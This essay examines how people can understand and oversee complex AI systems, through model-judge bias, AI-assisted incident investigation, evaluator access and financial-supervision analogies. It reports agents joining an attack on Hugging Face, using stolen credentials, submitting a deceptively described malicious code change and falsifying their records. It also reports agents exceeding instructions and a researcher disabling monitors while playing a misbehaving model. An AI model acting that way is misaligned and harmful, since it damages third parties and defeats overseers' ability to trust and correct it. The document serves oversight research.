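Models seem to share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some overlap is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but the more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, adds that models asked to grade answers tend to favour models similar to themselves. Both studies relied largely on questions with set answers, so the overlap could differ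 when models explain software.

Tang and colleagues had four models and three developers score summaries of code files from 1 to 4. When Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote the summaries using the new method, the judge models gave them an average of 3.9 and the developers gave them 1.9. The developers gave higher scores, 2.7 and 2.6, to the summaries Qwen wrote using two older methods, while the judge models scored those slightly lower than the new ones. Three of the judge models came from OpenAI, but the fourth, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave equally high scores. The gap between the judge models' scores and the developers' was much smaller for summaries by larger models.

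Models from different companies can also disagree widely. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude 4 judge how well the generated features covered the real ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from about 0.07 to 0.32, partly because Claude applied a stricter standard. A person can use such disagreements to decide which judgments to check, though they don't show which model is right.

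### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

The best evidence about a strong recent model comes from the July 2026 hacking incident, in which about 700 of the OpenAI agents on the unsanctioned message board joined an attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt (2026) describe how they tried to work out what had happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

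OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They had seven agreed questions to answer, about events up to 13 July. Their scope did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training.

| Visit | Transcripts | What they could work out |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later 285 | Little with confidence, because they didn't know how complete the records were |
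| 5–6 August | About 285 | The main kinds of message and much of the agents' reasoning |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who had written and read which messages, and how the large projects developed |

The set of 285 transcripts turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity.

The message board held over 70,000 messages and files, broken up into about 1.2 million entries. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At a normal reading speed, one person would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens. Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated most of the reading to analysis agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Much of the work followed this pattern:

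1. A model went through every transcript in twelve separate searches, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It sometimes sent further agents back to the transcripts, and then wrote a report.
3. The investigators read reports and checked selected passages, most of which the agents had picked out for them.

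This is a hierarchical summary with the investigators at the top. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which was far too much for the investigators to read. The writing was often hard to follow, and the agents often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

The investigators caught some errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. A later search designed to detect this falsification found it in at least 96 transcripts, but missed several cases that the investigators came across in other ways.

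The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

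So a second opinion from the same kind of agent pushed further in the wrong direction. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that it lied to them, but they couldn't rule that out and weren't confident they would have noticed.

Checking was difficult because a message or line of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of context. Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing, meant a phase of some project, but it was usually the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. The investigators had to defer substantially to the analysis agents, and they expect that other errors remain.

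They think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But they also judge that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, so they would have had hardly any overview instead of an unreliable one.

### Does the reader of an overview understand the system?

Even an accurate overview may give its reader only a shallow understanding. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (2025). People learned about a topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for somebody else. Those who read the summary wrote sparser and less original advice, which other people were less willing to follow.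 This happened even when both groups had seen the same core facts. Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to people learning more deeply when they have to find and combine the sources themselves.

The result is relevant because explaining something in one's own words is one of the abilities that count as grasping it, but a garden is much simpler than a claims service. The comparison may also be unfair to summaries, because a claims manager who doesn't read the overview won't read the 400 packages either.

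Overviews might work better as a way into the sources than as a replacement for them. *TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows a scientific paper as a tree of short summaries, which readers can open to reach the original text. Five researchers read one paper with the tool and another as an ordinary PDF. Zhang and colleagues report that the tool made it easier to skim and to find particular information. The study was very small, and finding information more easily doesn't necessarily mean understanding the paper better.

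Before building the tool, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six other researchers, who found AI summaries useful mainly for papers outside their own field. So people seem to rely on summaries most where they are least able to spot mistakes. The insurer's directors would have that difficulty with every component. Having a complete overview on the server might also make them feel they understood the service, just as Sloman and Rabb's volunteers felt they understood something when they learned scientists had an explanation for it.

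The investigators at OpenAI were unusually expert readers who could question their analysis agents and go back to the transcripts. They were still less confident that they understood this incident than simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the incident, so they couldn't test predictions about how it would behave under different conditions.

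### Checking an overview

| Check | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Links from each claim to its source | Claims that the source doesn't support | Facts that the overview leaves out |
| A second model | Errors that only the first model makes | Errors that both make |
| People checking a random sample | How common errors are | Rare but serious errors |
| Questions with known answers | Whether the overview leads to the right answer | Problems unlike those in the questions |

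Links take little effort to add and are worth having, but somebody has to follow them. Sung and colleagues partly solve the problem of omissions by listing important facts missing from a summary, as well as unsupported claims. However, a language model selects the important facts, and it could easily omit a rule about blank amounts.

A second model is a more useful check if it comes from a different company and starts from the code rather than the first model's explanation. Wijk and colleagues mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, with some help from another OpenAI model, so they had little protection against errors that OpenAI's models share.

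Checking randomly chosen claims gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If a person checks 100 of them and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. But a thousand pages with twenty claims each could still contain nearly 600 false claims. An evaluator embedded in a laboratory for months could check more, though still only a fraction of the total.

To find omissions, the sample has to come from the sources. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and had an agent look for the moment each one was written. It found this for 93 messages and identified a likely author for six more, so the investigators knew that the final set of transcripts was nearly complete.

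The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so an analysis agent helped build a method for estimating them from the occasions when an agent had looked up the time. The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and comparing each with its estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Most of the known times were easy to estimate because they were bunched together, so the test may make the method look more accurate than it is. Tests that use planted faults can have the same problem if those faults are easier to find than natural ones.

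Because the insurer can run the service, it can get known answers without guessing where the faults are. Suppose a claim has ten fields, and an engineer sets each one to blank or zero in a test copy, first alone and then in pairs, for a total of 20 single cases and 180 pairs. For each case, the engineer records what the service pays, then asks someone who has read only the overview to predict it. One of the single cases is a blank invoice amount, and a reader who expects the service to stop that claim will be wrong.

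## Which institutions hold the pieces, and can anyone put them together?

An engineer can blank out a field and see what the claims service pays because the insurer runs the service, but nobody runs the whole market for AI systems. Suppose a regulator wants to know what would happen to household claims across Europe if the laboratory's next foundation model handled blurred invoices differently. The laboratory, the document company, the fraud vendor and perhaps fifty insurers each hold some of the facts, and most have reasons not to share them.

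### Who knows what

| Who | What they know best | What stops others from learning it |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | How they trained a model, and what their unreleased models do | Trade secrets, and the risk of helping attackers |
| Companies that build on the models | Their instructions, thresholds and failures in daily use | Customers' privacy, contracts, fear of lawsuits |
| Outside evaluators | How a model behaved in the tests that its developer allowed | Confidentiality agreements |
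| Regulators | What companies must file or report | Legal duties of secrecy |
| Academics | How openly available models work inside | Very little, but they often can't study the most capable models |

The best data is on the laboratories. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, such as the size of the training data or the five main outside products that use the model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in the latest edition, from December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

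Part of the fall reflects changes in the Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, says that the team made several questions stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports did considerably better. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but didn't in 2025.

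Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. The gap about use is the most serious one here, because nobody can study combinations without knowing which ones exist. The Index also covers only the makers of foundation models, so it would not include the document company or the fraud vendor. (The AI Agent Index, which does look further down the chain, found similar silence there.)

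Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

Liability is a less obvious obstacle to sharing known faults. If the fraud vendor warns its customers that the scorer mishandles missing amounts, any customer who later sues can use the warning as evidence. American aviation has had a partial solution since the 1970s. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

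Even if companies are willing to share what they know, their facts may not fit together. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Banks had a similar problem with much simpler information when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Its trading partners struggled to add up what its many subsidiaries owed them, partly because the subsidiaries had no common identifiers. Regulators have since promoted a 20-character code for every company that trades in financial markets. Bills of materials could do a similar job for AI components.

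### What European law makes laboratories pass on

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documents:

| | For authorities | For companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see it | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system |
| What both contain | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, training data | The same headings, in less detail |
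| What only one contains | Design choices, training methods, computing power, energy use | How the model interacts with outside software and hardware, where relevant |

The documents for builders must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, but the provider may protect its trade secrets. Companies that have signed the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to answer builders' further questions, normally within 14 days. The public sees only a summary of the training content. Open-source models are mostly exempt, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also give the authorities their evaluation results and, where applicable, a description of how the software components feed into one another.

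The insurer would receive the laboratory's documents because it built the payment agent on the laboratory's model. The document company would receive them too, but it probably wouldn't have to give the insurer similar documents about its own model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The fraud vendor's use of the laboratory's model to label data wouldn't give the insurer a right to any documents either.

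The Act requires written agreements between the makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, but household claims aren't on its list of high-risk uses. So the insurer might not learn that a blank becomes a zero even if every supplier complied fully. Under Article 53, the laboratory also gives out information but receives none about what its customers have built.

### One evaluator and four companies

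METR, the evaluator whose staff investigated the Hugging Face incident, has come closest to combining private knowledge from rival laboratories. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with unpublished information about how it used and monitored them.

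METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were weaker at strategy and stealth. They often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't keep it running against a serious effort to shut it down.

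METR had to combine findings about the models and the monitors to judge how hard it would be for current models to fool the monitors. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still judged that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that had also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and because for hard tasks the models relied on written reasoning, which monitors can read.

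So the report does study the interaction between a company's agents and its safeguards. It does less to connect the companies. METR wrote a private report for each one and avoided inviting comparisons between them in the public version. METR was studying agents inside laboratories, so the report doesn't cover what customers build.

The terms also limited what readers could learn. Companies could redact unpublished information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies could also leave without an announcement, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

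### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in categories defined beforehand, and that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

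Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore got the conclusions without much of the support. This is the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described, except that METR could at least tell readers what kind of evidence was missing.

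METR's access to private evidence was still useful. Anthropic had judged that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. An outsider without that access would have had much less basis for disagreeing about the threshold.

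OpenAI chose four assessors in November, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced. Their terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the documents quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Assessor | Main question | Some of the terms |
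|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation? | Six weeks. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
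| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training? | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but under Apollo's terms a finding can't be redacted merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders employee-level access, but Transluce says it doesn't have this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding.

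Evaluators inside a laboratory can study a model together with the company's procedures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on those procedures as much as on the model. But OpenAI's four assessments will mostly produce separate findings. If Transluce discovers that a test misses deception, Apollo should put less weight on a model's good score on that test, yet none of the four seems to be responsible for making such connections. The board committee could make them if it received all four sets of findings in full.

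The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers far more subjects than any evaluator inside a laboratory and can compare findings from different fields. But because it reviews existing research, it mostly sets separate findings side by side and contains little about interactions that nobody has studied publicly.

### What bank supervisors missed

Financial supervisors have much longer experience with systems whose parts belong to rival companies. Before 2008 they mostly checked whether each bank was sound. Suppose ten banks each plan to raise cash in an emergency by selling €2 billion of the same bonds, and buyers can absorb €5 billion before the price collapses. A supervisor who examines each bank separately will find its plan sensible, but none of the plans will work in a general crisis, when the banks may try to sell €20 billion at once.

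In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked economists in London why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming. The British Academy replied the following July in a letter signed by the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy. They wrote that many people had foreseen parts of the crisis, that most people seemed to be doing their own jobs properly, and that no single authority was responsible for the combined result. They mainly blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the system as a whole.

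One response was to test many banks against the same imagined disaster. In 2009, American supervisors did this with 19 large banks and found that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. The published results seem to have calmed investors, although the government had also promised to supply any capital that the banks couldn't raise. But tests of this kind mostly add up losses calculated bank by bank, without accounting for how one bank's response affects another.

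The Bank of England went further in an exercise it completed in 2024. About 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms described how they would respond to a severe market shock. The Bank combined their answers, estimated the effect on markets, and asked the firms to respond again. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make. A supervisor who saw only one firm's plan might have found it reasonable.

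Governments also created boards to watch the whole financial system, including Britain's Financial Policy Committee, the European Systemic Risk Board and the US Financial Stability Oversight Council.

### Has watching the whole system worked?

The evidence is mixed, and nobody can test how the 2008 crisis would have gone with better supervision. *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) concluded that macro stress tests are poor at giving early warning in calm times but can be useful once a crisis has begun. In July 2010, Ireland's two largest banks passed a Europe-wide stress test. Four months later, Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

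A board can also know about a weakness that remains unfixed. In 2018, the Financial Policy Committee looked at borrowing by British pension funds. In September 2022, a sudden fall in government bond prices forced many of these funds to sell those bonds at the same time, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England had to buy £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. Many of the investment vehicles involved were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, under other regulators.

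An institution's powers seem to matter as much as its knowledge. *Would Macroprudential Regulation Have Prevented the Last Crisis?* (Aikman, Bridges and colleagues, 2019) compares the new boards' powers with the measures that might have made the 2008 crisis less severe. The researchers thought the American council would make little difference in a similar crisis because it wasn't designed to take such measures. They thought a board like Britain's had a better chance, but it would still have to spot the danger early and keep politicians' support while it acted.

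A comparable exercise for AI could ask fifty insurers what they would do if one laboratory's model became unavailable for a week. Thirty might plan to switch to the same rival model, which might not have the capacity to serve them all, and twenty might plan to hire the same temporary claims staff. This would probably be easier to arrange than a full exchange of explanations, because the insurers wouldn't have to reveal how their services work. It would reveal conflicts between the plans, but not the four rules behind the €9,000 payment.

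European insurers already file some of the information such an exercise would need. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, which supervisors use to find suppliers that many firms depend on. The registers could show that thirty insurers use the same laboratory, but not necessarily that a fraud-detection vendor had once used that laboratory's model to label its data. They also wouldn't list free software packages that insurers use without a contract.

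### One body or several?

The main argument for a central body is that some facts are useful only together. If each evaluator knows only one of the rules behind the €9,000 payment, and their agreements forbid them to share what they know, hiring more evaluators won't explain the payment. Adding evaluators helps much more when each can find a flaw alone. If three evaluators using independent methods each have a 60% chance of spotting a flaw in one model, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

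A central body could combine those facts if someone thought to ask, and it could demand information that companies won't volunteer. But if it misunderstood something, there might be nobody else with enough access to notice. It would also hold every laboratory's secrets, which would make it a very attractive target for spies and criminals. METR, which holds much less sensitive information, reported that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May (METR, 2026). It believes they reached no sensitive information, but regards both incidents as near-misses.

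Laboratories can pool some knowledge. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, have voluntarily agreed to share information. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. Anthropic, as quoted by VentureBeat, argued afterward that no single research team could explore every useful kind of test. But the document company and the fraud vendor aren't frontier laboratories, so this sharing wouldn't include them.

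The economist Friedrich Hayek offered a reason to doubt that anyone needs to put the pieces together. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the most important economic knowledge is of particular times and places, and that it is scattered among millions of people, so a central planner could never collect it. For example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and people around the world use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know why. He wrote that people act as one market because their limited fields of vision overlap enough for the relevant information to spread.

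Similarly, programmers abandon an unreliable software package without working out why it fails, and an insurer that loses money on a bad fraud scorer will buy another. Hayek's argument is also a reason to worry that reporting forms will miss local knowledge. A clerk may know that one repair firm's invoices always scan badly, but no regulator would think to ask about it.

But a price reflects only the costs that somebody has noticed and has to pay. If the service wrongly pays out €9,000, the insurer loses money and has good reason to investigate. When the service wrongly refuses a claim, the customer bears the loss and may never discover the error, and the insurer's costs may even fall. Prices can also be wrong for everyone at once. In early 2007, insurance against a large bank's default was very cheap, which encouraged people to take more risk. And markets correct prices by trial and error,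 which works better for tin than for rare failures that hit many companies on the same day.

Hayek's argument seems strongest for choosing and replacing components, where mistakes are frequent, minor and visible to those they harm. It is much weaker for shared suppliers. A supervisor could keep a record of who depends on those suppliers and run joint exercises without knowing the inner workings of every model. Several evaluators could study the models and check one another's conclusions if their contracts let them exchange evidence. At present, an evaluator can usually tell the public that a laboratory removed something important, but can't show the removed material to another evaluator.
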